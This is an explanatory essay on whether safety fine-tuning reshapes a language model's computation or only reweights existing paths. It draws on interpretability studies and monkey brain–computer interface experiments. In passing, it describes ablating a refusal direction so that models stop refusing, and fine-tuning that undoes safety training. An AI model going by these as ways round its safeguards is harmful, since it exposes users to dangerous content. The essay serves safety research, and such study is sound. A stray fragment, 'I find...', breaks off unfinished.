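# Does safety fine-tuning reshape a model's computation or only reweight paths already inside it?

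## What safety fine-tuning is, and what the question asks

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests or otherwise avoid harmful output. By the time it starts, the model has already trained on trillions of words of text and learned grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of dangerous knowledge. Developers then give it a comparatively small amount of further training on how to behave. After this, a model that might have continued a request for bomb-making instructions like any other text replies that it cannot help.

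Researchers disagree about what safety fine-tuning, the last stage of training, does inside the model. It may create new computations, or it may only change how often, and on which inputs, the model uses computations it already had. Brain–computer interface experiments raise a similar question in neuroscience. In these experiments, people and animals quickly learn tasks that reuse existing patterns of neural activity but struggle with tasks that need new ones.

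### From base model to aligned model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Trillions of repetitions produce a base model, which continues text. Pretraining doesn't reward helpfulness or refusal as such, but a base model will produce either when the preceding text makes it likely.

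The Allen Institute for AI published the data and checkpoints from every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, so we can compare the size of the stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then on another 50 or 100 billion for handling long documents. All later training is post-training, and it produces the aligned model. For the larger version, with 32 billion weights, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs of each post-training stage with different settings.

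Safety takes up a small part of those nine days. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that follows the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million examples for the first post-training stage and 150,000 pairs of answers for the second. CoCoNot, a safety dataset in the mix, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining. For safety, the requests are harmful and the answers are refusals. Someone has to write or generate these examples, and *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that the results depend on what the dataset covers.

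In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The language model then generates answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the ones that score well. The reward model only approximates what people want. For instance, if the raters liked being agreed with, the training can produce flattery.

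Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, typically a copy of the model from before this stage. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The variable $v$ runs over all possible next tokens, $P(v)$ is the probability the model in training gives to $v$, and $Q(v)$ is the probability the reference model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows when $P$ gives high probability to tokens that $Q$ considered unlikely. Suppose an answer could begin with only two tokens, one refusing and one complying, and training raised the probability of the refusing token from 10% to 90%. The divergence at that position would be about 1.76, using natural logarithms. The same formula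 measures how far post-training has moved the predictions at each token of a response when $P$ is the aligned model and $Q$ is the base model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed as a cheaper alternative, does without the reward model and without fresh answers during training. It needs only a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. In safety training, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes it, the chosen answer can be a refusal and the rejected one the harmful content itself. For each such triplet the algorithm minimises

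$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant that sets how closely the new model has to stay to the old one. In words, the chosen answer should gain probability relative to the rejected answer, with both gains counted from where the reference model stood.

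*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out how RLHF with a KL penalty and DPO come from the same objective, which has an exact solution. The ideal new model multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This solution reweights the old model's outputs, but it doesn't specify the computation that produces them. A network can reach the same output probabilities through many different internal computations, and the solution doesn't determine which one training finds. It also rules out very little, because the old model already gives every possible text some probability, however small.

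Safety fine-tuning has a large effect on behaviour. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave harmful requests to twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion weights and had another model judge the answers. On SORRY-Bench, a standard set of such requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate was 3.9% for the final Instruct model, which answers directly, and 7.6% for the final Think model, which writes out its reasoning first. In the Instruct line, the rate had already fallen to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It then rose with DPO and came partly back down with reinforcement learning.

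### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two kinds of block. Attention blocks move information between token positions, so the list for one token can include information from earlier tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks process the information at each position separately.

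Neither block overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to the list, so that the list at any layer is a running sum of the original token and everything the blocks have written so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

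where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention block has added its part. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The numbers at one layer and one token are an activation. Because everything stays in one sum, late blocks can pick up what early blocks wrote, and fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour either by changing what a block writes or by changing how strongly a later block responds to it.

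An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and many properties of the text seem to vary along particular lines in that space, called directions. Researchers usually find a direction by running the model on prompts that have the property and prompts that lack it, averaging each group's activations, and subtracting one average from the other. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models. Erasing the resulting direction from the residual stream made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

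The direction found depends on where the activations are read. Arditi and colleagues read them just after the end of the user's instruction. Readings at the instruction's last token give a different direction, which *HARC* (2026) treats as a representation of harmfulness, separate from refusal. If the two are separate, fine-tuning could act on either. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction can steer refusal without being the model's only representation of it, or a complete one.

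### Two positions

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) state the first position bluntly in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. They write that safety training "merely increases the probability of existing refusal behavior patterns", and that the model can still produce harmful content but is less likely to do so. They argue by analogy with other researchers' finding that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks redistributes the use of abilities a model already has. Their own experiments test whether refusals hold up under attack, and do not look inside the model.

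More direct support comes from base models, which should already refuse sometimes if fine-tuning only strengthens refusal. The 2024 forum post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that three base models refused 48% of 100 harmful instructions on average, against 90% for the chat models made from them. The refusal direction also carried over between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. It carried over less well for LLaMA 1 7B, and the post suggests that fine-tuning may have changed that model's mechanism more drastically.

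How much this proves depends on what was in the base model's training data. Text written by ChatGPT has been widespread on the web since late 2022, and some developers deliberately include instructions and answers in pretraining, as Ettinger and colleagues did in the middle stage of Olmo 3. A base model's refusals may therefore come indirectly from alignment training. LLaMA 1 is a useful test because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the requests, though in short, blunt statements rather than the long moral explanations its chat version gave.

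In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran a cleaner causal test on a related behaviour, in which models abandon a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one. They traced much of the effect to a few attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) and found these heads already operating this way in base models. Copying the base model's query and output weights for those heads into an aligned model barely changed how often it abandoned correct answers. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, was enough to make the behaviour appear in chat format. This evidence suggests that post-training changed when and how strongly the models used an existing mechanism, though refusal may work differently.

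The second position is that post-training can create internal structure that the base model lacked. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by breaking its activations into features, each of which often corresponds to a recognisable concept. In one test, they prompted the model to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. Across many such prompts, they found features for specific dangers that feed into general "harmful request" features, which in turn lead to refusal. The specific features are active mostly on text like that used in pretraining, while the general ones are active mostly in conversations with an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns concepts of separate kinds of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning connects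 them.

They offer this as a hypothesis, and it should be treated as one for now. Part of their evidence is that feature sets derived only from pretraining text contained very few refusal features. That could be because the base model has none, or because pretraining text rarely activates them.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues fitted one shared set of features to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and looked for features that only the chat model uses. They showed that the standard method lists many features as new that the base model also has. With a corrected method, they still found some chat-specific features, including several that respond to different triggers for refusal. They also note that many studies have assumed fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing abilities, and that conclusive evidence for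 this "remains elusive".

The positions are closer than they sound. In Lindsey and colleagues' account, fine-tuning forms new connections between features for particular dangers that the model already had. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a new connection between existing parts counts as new structure.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, takes a cautious middle position. Experiments that remove or amplify refusal give causal evidence that, in the models tested so far, refusal is modular, meaning separable from the rest of the computation. Ulurmak and Kurban write that this "does not show that safety as a whole is merely an appended filter". Their caution is fair, because refusal is only one of several safe behaviours, and the easiest to count.

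### What hangs on the answer

If safety training only makes harmful answers less likely, the knowledge behind those answers is still in the weights, and anyone who gets past the refusal can access it. This matters most for models whose weights are public, because users can alter them. Finding that safety training reshapes the computation would not show that this knowledge is gone, because a model could acquire an entirely new refusal mechanism and keep every dangerous fact it learned.

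The answer also matters for how a model handles unfamiliar requests. Shida and colleagues use Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation, which is that pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model can be capable of fulfilling requests that it hasn't learned to refuse. Reweighting could avoid this problem if the base model already represents harm broadly, because strengthening the path from that representation to refusal could also affect requests that no safety dataset contains.

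Developers and users routinely fine-tune aligned models for new purposes, and *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes how this can undo safety training even when nobody intends it. One suggested reason is that post-training, with its small datasets, often changes the weights only modestly. Another is shallow alignment, in which safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Models trained on safety material during pretraining retain their safety better under later fine-tuning. But *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the gains from safety training survived a later round of helpfulness training in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

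## What brain–computer interface experiments show about easy and hard learning

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records activity from part of the brain and converts it, using a formula the experimenter chose, into the movement of a cursor or other object on a screen. Because the experimenter knows which patterns of activity would solve the task, they can check whether the brain was already producing them before learning began. BCIs can therefore help distinguish learning that reuses existing activity from learning that needs new patterns.

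Researchers can't make this check for ordinary skills. When someone practises a tennis serve, electrodes could reach only a tiny share of the neurons involved, and nobody knows precisely how those neurons move the arm. In a BCI, the recorded neurons are the only ones that control the cursor directly. If control improves while the formula stays the same, the activity of those neurons must have changed, and the recordings show how.

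### The intrinsic manifold

In *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), Sadtler, Quick and colleagues studied two rhesus monkeys, J and L. Each had an array of 96 electrodes in the part of the primary motor cortex that controls the arm. An electrode picks up voltage spikes from nearby neurons, and the researchers treated each usable electrode as one "neural unit", which gave them 85 to 91 units a day. The monkey had 7.5 seconds on each trial to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets around it. It got juice if it succeeded and a short time-out if it failed.

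Counting each unit's spikes in a 45-millisecond window gives a list of about 90 numbers. Like an activation in a language model, this list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Some units fire together because they share an input, while others suppress each other's firing. These correlations keep the points close to a region with far fewer dimensions, called the intrinsic manifold.

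The researchers located the manifold anew each day from about 80 calibration trials. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many correlated measurements by a few shared influences:

$$z\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\qquad u\mid z\sim\mathcal N(\Lambda z+\mu,\ \Psi)$$

Here $u$ is the list of spike counts and $z$ is a list of ten hidden factors. The matrix $\Lambda$ specifies how strongly each factor drives each unit, $\mu$ is the average activity, and $\Psi$ describes each unit's independent noise. The manifold is the ten-dimensional space that the columns of $\Lambda$ span, which contains every pattern that a mixture of the ten factors could produce.

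Sadtler and colleagues chose ten dimensions for consistency. Their later estimates of the best number for each day ranged from 4 to 16 and averaged 9.8. On 78 of the 88 days, the ten-dimensional model fitted the data about as well as the best model.

### Changing the map from activity to movement

To move the cursor, the computer first estimated the ten factors from the spike counts. It then converted them into horizontal and vertical velocities with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy readings. The researchers called this the intuitive mapping because the monkeys could use it from the start. The monkeys hit nearly every target, usually in about a second.

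After 250 to 400 trials, the researchers changed the map in one of two ways. In a within-manifold perturbation, they shuffled the ten factors before passing them to the Kalman filter. The monkey's natural patterns still moved the cursor, but in unfamiliar directions. The monkey could regain control by using those same patterns for different targets.

In an outside-manifold perturbation, the experimenters shuffled the units before estimating the factors, so spikes from one electrode might count as spikes from another. For good control, the monkey now had to produce patterns of activity that went against the natural correlations between units and that its motor cortex did not normally produce. For example, units that normally fired together might have to fire separately.

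The monkeys had 400 to 600 trials with the changed map, followed by 200 with the intuitive one. Nothing on the screen indicated which kind of perturbation was in force. To measure learning, Sadtler and colleagues combined the success rate and the time taken to reach a target into a two-number performance score, $P$, and calculated

$$\text{amount of learning}=\max_j\frac{(P_j-P_1)\cdot(P_B-P_1)}{\lVert P_B-P_1\rVert^2}$$

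where $P_B$ is performance with the intuitive map, $P_1$ is performance in the first 50 trials after the change, and $P_j$ is performance in the $j$th block of 50. A value of 0 means no improvement and 1 means full recovery. Taking the best block gives a generous estimate, but it is equally generous to both kinds of perturbation.

The monkeys regained proficient control after within-manifold perturbations, but their performance stayed impaired after outside-manifold ones. Monkey J completed 28 within-manifold and 39 outside-manifold sessions. Monkey L completed 14 and 15, although the counts in the paper's methods section imply 14 and 14. The difference in learning was significant for both monkey J (p < $10^{-6}$) and monkey L (p < $10^{-3}$). The learning score combined speed and success rate. Both monkeys' speed improved more under within-manifold perturbations, but the difference in success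 rate fell just short of significance for monkey L (p = 0.088).

The experimenters also tested learning by restoring the intuitive map, which should temporarily worsen the performance of an animal that has adapted to a new one. The monkeys' performance dropped briefly after within-manifold perturbations but not after outside-manifold ones, which suggests that they had learned little or nothing from the outside-manifold perturbations. This after-effect was clear in monkey J. Monkey L showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) later found that learning a new map can also leave a "memory trace" in the activity used for the familiar task.

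### Were the outside-manifold maps simply harder?

Sadtler and colleagues tested five possible reasons, unrelated to the manifold, why a monkey might fail to learn a map. One was initial difficulty, but both kinds of perturbation reduced performance by about the same amount at first, so the outside-manifold maps were not harder to use from the start. Another was that the outside-manifold maps lay farther from the intuitive map, which would have made the monkeys search more widely, but the angles between the intuitive map and the new maps were similar for both kinds.

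The researchers also considered how much individual neurons would have to change. Each neuron in motor cortex is most active for movements in one direction, its preferred direction. For each map, they calculated how far the preferred directions would have to turn for the monkey to regain control with as little change in activity as possible. The turns were comparable across the maps.

The size of the search was a more serious problem. There are about 3.6 million ways to shuffle ten factors and more than $10^{100}$ ways to shuffle 90 units. The outside-manifold maps for monkey J also involved about 39 dimensions of the neural space on average, compared with ten for the within-manifold maps. For monkey L, the researchers therefore sorted the most active units into ten groups and shuffled whole groups to make the two search spaces equal in size. Monkey L still learned the within-manifold maps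 better. The monkeys hardly moved their hands under either kind of map, which counts against the fifth possibility, that they were moving their hands differently.

Some of these properties helped explain why maps of the same kind, whether within-manifold or outside-manifold, differed in difficulty, though not in the same way for the two animals. They did not explain the difference in difficulty between the two kinds.

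None of the five checks addresses motivation. The researchers excluded sessions in which a monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials with the new map. For monkey J, this removed 9 of 48 outside-manifold sessions but only 2 of 30 within-manifold ones. The animal may have given up sooner when its efforts had no effect. Excluding these sessions probably made the reported difference smaller, if anything, but a monkey can also fail to learn because it stops trying.

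### Reusing a fixed repertoire

The manifold contains every mixture of the ten factors, including many that a monkey never produces. A monkey that learned a within-manifold map could have used new patterns inside the manifold or patterns it was already producing. To separate these possibilities, we need the idea of a repertoire, the set of patterns the animal actually produces across all its intended movements.

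In 2018, members of the same group examined this in 48 experiments with monkeys J and L and a third monkey, N. All used within-manifold perturbations. The map from activity to cursor movement had the form

$$v_t = A\,v_{t-1} + B\,z_t + c$$

where $v_t$ is the cursor's velocity at time $t$ and $z_t$ is the list of ten factors. The matrix $A$ smooths the movement from one moment to the next, $B$ determines how hard and in which direction each factor pushes the cursor, and $c$ is a constant. The perturbation changed $B$. Since ten factors determine only two velocities, many different patterns can produce the same movement, and a monkey could improve in more than one way. The group compared three strategies.

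- **Realignment** is the best possible strategy. The monkey produces whatever patterns give the fastest and most accurate control under the new map, including patterns that it has never produced before, as long as they lie in the manifold.
- **Rescaling** compensates for the new strength of each factor. If a factor now has less influence on the cursor, the monkey varies it more, and if a factor has more influence, the monkey varies it less. People and monkeys make similar adjustments in ordinary reaching when an experimenter changes how far an arm movement appears to go.
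- **Reassociation** keeps the repertoire fixed and links its patterns to different intentions. A pattern that the monkey used to produce when aiming left might now serve for aiming up.

To turn these into predictions, the group calculated the patterns that would give the best control under each strategy, subject to realistic firing rates and realistic noise. For reassociation, the calculation could use only patterns recorded before learning. The strategies then differ in three measurable ways:

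| | Repertoire after learning | Variation in a factor that gained influence over the cursor | Cursor control after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realignment | New patterns appear | Increases | Much better than the monkeys achieved |
| Rescaling | New patterns appear | Decreases | Slightly better than the monkeys achieved |
| Reassociation | Stays the same | Stays the same | About what the monkeys achieved |

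The recordings matched all three predictions of reassociation. The patterns after learning were about as close to their nearest neighbours among the earlier patterns as reassociation predicted, and much closer than the other two strategies predicted. The variation in each factor did not tend to follow that factor's new influence on the cursor. The monkeys also remained slower than with the intuitive map, by about as much as a fixed repertoire would imply.

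The monkeys' modest performance could mean that they had only begun to realign, but the changes in their neural patterns do not fit that explanation. By the group's calculation, shifting the patterns for each movement about 15% of the way towards the best solution would have been enough to match the monkeys' performance. A shift that small would barely alter the repertoire as a whole, but it would also barely alter the patterns used for any single movement, and those had changed a great deal. For a given target, the monkeys often produced patterns they had previously used for other targets, so they had not merely stopped using patterns that no longer worked.

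In *Set in one's thoughts*, a commentary on this work, Galgali and Mante point out that the best solution required little novelty. The outside-manifold perturbations of 2014 required new patterns, but here the monkeys only needed to produce stronger versions of patterns they already had. They still did not do so, and motor cortex therefore seems less flexible than the manifold alone would suggest.

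Galgali and Mante also raise the possibility that the monkeys would have changed their repertoire had they tried harder, which the original researchers acknowledged nobody can completely rule out. The main evidence against this is that, among the many ways to reassign existing patterns, the monkeys found those that gave the most accurate control, which animals that were not trying would be unlikely to do. The monkeys also still had something to gain, since their performance had not fully recovered. Finally, the repertoire did not change more in experiments where a change would have helped more.

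I find...

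## What reweighting and reshaping mean in a language model

In the brain–computer interface experiments, the monkeys' behaviour changed while their repertoire of activity patterns stayed much the same. A language model can change at four levels: its weights, its repertoire of activations, the causal path from input to output, and its next-token probabilities. Any of the last three can stay the same while the weights change. Some of the disagreement about safety fine-tuning comes from people measuring different levels.

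### Four levels of change

Fine-tuning always changes a model's weights, but the size of that change is a poor measure of how much the computation changes. Swapping two neurons in an MLP block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives thousands of weights new values but leaves the model computing exactly what it did before. But a tiny change to a few particular weights can reverse an answer.

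For the repertoire, write $h_\ell(x;\theta)$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ when a model with weights $\theta$ has just read the text $x$. The repertoire at that layer is the set

$$\mathcal R_\ell(\theta)=\{\,h_\ell(x;\theta) : x\in X\,\}$$

where $X$ contains every text the model could read. Reassociation leaves this set alone and changes which texts produce which of its members.

A causal path is a chain of internal steps, each of which affects the next. A mention of chlorine gas might activate a representation of toxic gases, which activates a representation of harmful requests, which raises the probability of a refusal. Researchers test a step by altering its activation and checking whether the later steps and the answer change too. A path can change while the repertoire stays fixed, for example if a late block starts responding to a pattern that previously had no effect on it.

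The output distribution is the easiest level to measure, but it leaves the other three open.

Reweighting changes how strongly, or on which inputs, a model uses its existing internal paths, without forming new ones. Reshaping creates internal features or causal steps that the base model did not have. Neither definition depends on how far the weights moved or how much the behaviour changed, so a model could go from never refusing to always refusing by reweighting alone.

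Under these definitions, a new connection between two old features counts as reshaping. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning connects features for particular dangers to a general feature for harmful requests. This would be reshaping if the base model had no such connection, but reweighting if it already had a weak one. The line between a weak connection and none is blurry, because in a dense network almost everything has a tiny effect on everything else. A reasonable standard is to count a step as present in the base model if altering it changes the output clearly more than altering a random direction by the same amount.

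The repertoire poses a similar difficulty, because nobody can run a model on every possible text. A pattern that never appears when a base model is run on a thousand harmful requests might appear when it is run on a forum moderator's refusal. A pattern is therefore "new" only relative to the texts tried, and a fair test has to include texts in which a person refuses.

### A worked example

Suppose the activation vector at one layer has only three numbers. The base model uses the first two and leaves the third at zero on every input, so all its activations lie in a plane. A later block multiplies the three numbers by −2, 3 and 0 and adds the results to get a refusal score $s$. A logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts the score into a probability of refusing.

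A harmful request gives the activation (0.9, 0.3, 0). The score is −0.9, and the model refuses 29% of the time. Training could raise this to 91% in at least three ways:

| | Activation | Multipliers in the later block | Score | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (0.9, 0.3, 0) | (−2, 3, 0) | −0.9 | 29% |
| Activation moves within the plane | (0.2, 0.9, 0) | (−2, 3, 0) | 2.3 | 91% |
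| Later block responds more to the second number | (0.9, 0.3, 0) | (−2, 13.7, 0) | 2.3 | 91% |
| Activation leaves the plane and the later block responds to the third number | (0.9, 0.3, 0.8) | (−2, 3, 4) | 2.3 | 91% |

Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell the three trained models apart. Moving the activation to (0.2, 0.9, 0) keeps it in the old plane. If the base model already produced that pattern on other texts, such as a request it refused, the change is reassociation. If no text ever produced it, the repertoire has grown slightly, much as it would have if the monkeys had realigned their activity. That is still reweighting, because the pattern is a new mixture of two features that the model already had and that already affected the score. Raising the second multiplier from 3 to 13.7 is also reweighting, and it leaves the activations at this layer unchanged.

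The last row is reshaping. The share of the new activation's squared length that lies outside the old plane is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.9^2+0.3^2+0.8^2}=\frac{0.64}{1.54}\approx 42\%$$

The new multiplier matters as much as the new activation. If the third multiplier had stayed at zero, the activation would still have left the plane, but the score would have stayed at −0.9. To show that a model has a new mechanism, it is therefore not enough to find an unfamiliar activation without also showing that the unfamiliar part affects the answer.

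Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a base model's activations are seldom exactly zero in any of them. Researchers therefore have to choose a cut-off, for instance by keeping the directions that account for 95% of the variance. If $P$ projects an activation $h$ onto those directions, the share of $h$ outside them is $\lVert h-Ph\rVert^2/\lVert h\rVert^2$. Some of the base model's own activations will also lie partly outside, so the useful comparison is between the aligned model and the base model on the same fresh texts.

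### Lazy and rich training

Learning theory has a more exact version of the distinction. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, compare a model $f$ with its linearisation around the starting weights $w_0$:

$$\bar f(w)=f(w_0)+Df(w_0)\,(w-w_0)$$

The term $Df(w_0)$ measures how much a tiny change in each weight would change each output. The real model and the linearised one always behave alike for the first few steps of training. Chizat and colleagues call training lazy when the two stay close until training stops.

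Training the linearised model can only change the proportions in which it adds up the responses in $Df(w_0)$. Those responses act as its features, and they stay fixed throughout training. In very wide networks the hidden activations hardly change either, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the internal representations in this regime as essentially frozen. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the representations adapt to the task during training.

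Take a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$. It multiplies its input by $a$ to get a hidden activation, then multiplies that by $b$ to get the output. With an input of 1, the output is $ab$. Suppose training has to raise the output by 2.

If both weights start at 10, they only need to grow to about 10.1. The hidden activation changes by 1%, and the linearisation predicts the final output almost perfectly (101.99 instead of 102). If both start at 0.1, they need to grow to about 1.42. The hidden activation becomes about fourteen times as large, and the linearisation predicts an output of 0.27 instead of 2.01. The output rises by 2 in both cases, but only the second requires a large internal change.

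For training that minimises squared error, Chizat and colleagues give a quantity that guarantees laziness when it is far below 1:

$$\kappa=\lVert f(w_0)-y^*\rVert\;\frac{\lVert D^2f(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert Df(w_0)\rVert^2}$$

Here $y^*$ is the target output and $D^2f$ measures how quickly the responses change as the weights move. In the two-weight model, $\kappa$ is 0.01 for the large starting weights and 100 for the small ones. The first factor is the distance from the starting output to the target, so, other things being equal, a model that already nearly does the task trains more lazily. This gives some reason to expect fine-tuning to be lazier than pretraining.

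Chizat and colleagues found that standard image-recognition networks performed worse when forced into the lazy regime, so lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning in general. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies a simpler case, in which a small network has to learn the concept of two symbols being the same. A rich network forms hidden weights suited to the comparison, while a lazy one cannot and relies on statistical associations that take far more training examples to learn.

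Several studies suggest that fine-tuning a language model can be lazy. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked why a model with a hundred million weights can learn from a few dozen examples without memorising them. Across 14 language tasks, they found that fine-tuning often behaved like the linearised model when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, as in pretraining. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the linearised model to predict how well different fine-tuning choices will work.

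Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025), in *SliceFine*, trained only a thin, arbitrarily chosen slice of each weight matrix, often a single row or column, and moved the slice a few times during training. This performed as well as other methods that train a small share of the weights. They argue that pretraining has already produced the features the task needs, so almost any slice has access to them. This explanation held less well on unfamiliar material, where training was less "lazy" (it changed the model's existing features more) and the slices had to be wider.

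None of this settles how safety training works. Fine-tuning on a task phrased as filling in a missing word is much simpler than several stages of supervised, preference and reinforcement training. The linear approximation can hold for one stage but fail for all the stages combined.

The lazy regime also doesn't correspond exactly to reweighting. Lazy training nearly rules out new features, but rich training need not produce any, since a model's activations can change a lot while it still uses only its existing features. Whether features stay fixed in lazy training also depends on how one defines a feature, and *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes a definition under which they evolve.

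### Network models in which the levels come apart

Two groups of neuroscientists have simulated Sadtler and colleagues' experiment with artificial networks, in which they could choose which weights were allowed to change. Both modeled motor cortex with recurrent networks, whose units feed their activity back to one another at every time step.

In *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, Feulner and Clopath (2021) trained 20 networks to move a cursor, changed the map from activity to movement, and then retrained the recurrent weights. At first they gave each unit an error signal that correctly specified how its activity should change to fix the cursor's movement. With this signal, the networks learned within-manifold and outside-manifold maps equally well.

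The weights changed by about the same amount for both kinds of map, and about as much as in the original training. But after within-manifold learning, the manifold overlapped heavily with the old one. Only the other kind of learning moved the activity into new dimensions, and comparing how much the weights changed would not have revealed this difference.

The networks' performance also did not always match the change in their activity. After outside-manifold learning, they controlled the cursor well, although their activity had only partly aligned with the new map. In other simulations, Feulner and Clopath let only some of the connections change, and activity stayed near the original manifold but control remained poor, even for some within-manifold maps.

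The monkeys' difficulty with outside-manifold maps reappeared when Feulner and Clopath corrupted the error signal, either by adding noise to it or by sending it to only some of the units. At intermediate levels of noise, the networks learned within-manifold maps better than outside-manifold ones. They also had the network estimate the error signal by comparing its activity with the cursor's movement. A handful of trials was enough for a within-manifold map, but the method failed completely for outside-manifold maps unless they introduced the new map gradually.

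In *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*, Gurnani et al. froze the recurrent weights and retrained only the weights that bring in information about the target and the cursor. After 200 trials, the median normalised improvement in success rate was 0.9 for within-manifold maps and 0.4 for outside-manifold maps. The structure of the activity hardly changed, with the share of variance inside the original manifold falling by a median of 0.03 for within-manifold maps and 0.07 for outside-manifold maps. These networks changed their behaviour by changing the inputs to a fixed recurrent circuit, which is close to what reweighting means in a language model.

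When Gurnani et al. retrained the recurrent weights instead, the networks learned both kinds of map almost perfectly and their activity reorganised much more. At the same percentile of each distribution for within-manifold maps, the original manifold kept 94% of its variance when only the input weights changed, 78% when the recurrent weights changed, and 90% in the monkeys. The monkeys therefore look more like the networks that learned through their inputs.

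A further simulation suggests why outside-manifold maps are hard to learn. In some networks, a separate controller sent corrections through only four channels, and those networks struggled with outside-manifold maps. With twelve channels, networks learned both kinds of map well, even though their activity before learning was about as low-dimensional as in the other networks. The manifold therefore seems to indicate which maps are hard, while the difficulty itself comes from the small number of channels through which learning can influence the activity.

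### The argument from brains to language models

The argument for reweighting by analogy with the brain assumes that fast learning reuses existing patterns, that safety fine-tuning is fast learning, and that whatever limits fast learning in the brain also limits fine-tuning. If all three assumptions are true, safety fine-tuning should mostly link old activations to new inputs.

Good evidence from monkeys supports the premise that fast learning reuses existing patterns, at least for learning within a few hours. Monkeys can also learn outside-manifold maps over several days of progressive training, so the limit is on how fast they learn. Ease of learning also varies inside the manifold. In *De novo motor learning creates structure in neural activity that shapes adaptation* (2024), Chang, Perich and colleagues trained recurrent networks on one to four reaching movements and then rotated the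 output by 10 degrees. Networks trained on several movements adapted faster, but only when the required change was small and fitted the way earlier training had organised their activity. When the change was large or did not fit, that organisation hindered adaptation.

Reusing patterns also doesn't imply fixed wiring. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (2026), Daie, Aitken and colleagues rewarded mice for raising the activity of a single neuron in motor cortex, and the mice improved within about 40 trials. At the end of each day, the researchers stimulated small groups of neurons with light and recorded which others responded. Pairs whose activity had become more correlated during the task tended to have stronger connections afterwards. The relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.06 over 82,000 pairs), and the measurements were a day apart, so some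 of the change may have come after the learning. Still, the result counts against the view that learning changes only the inputs to the local circuit.

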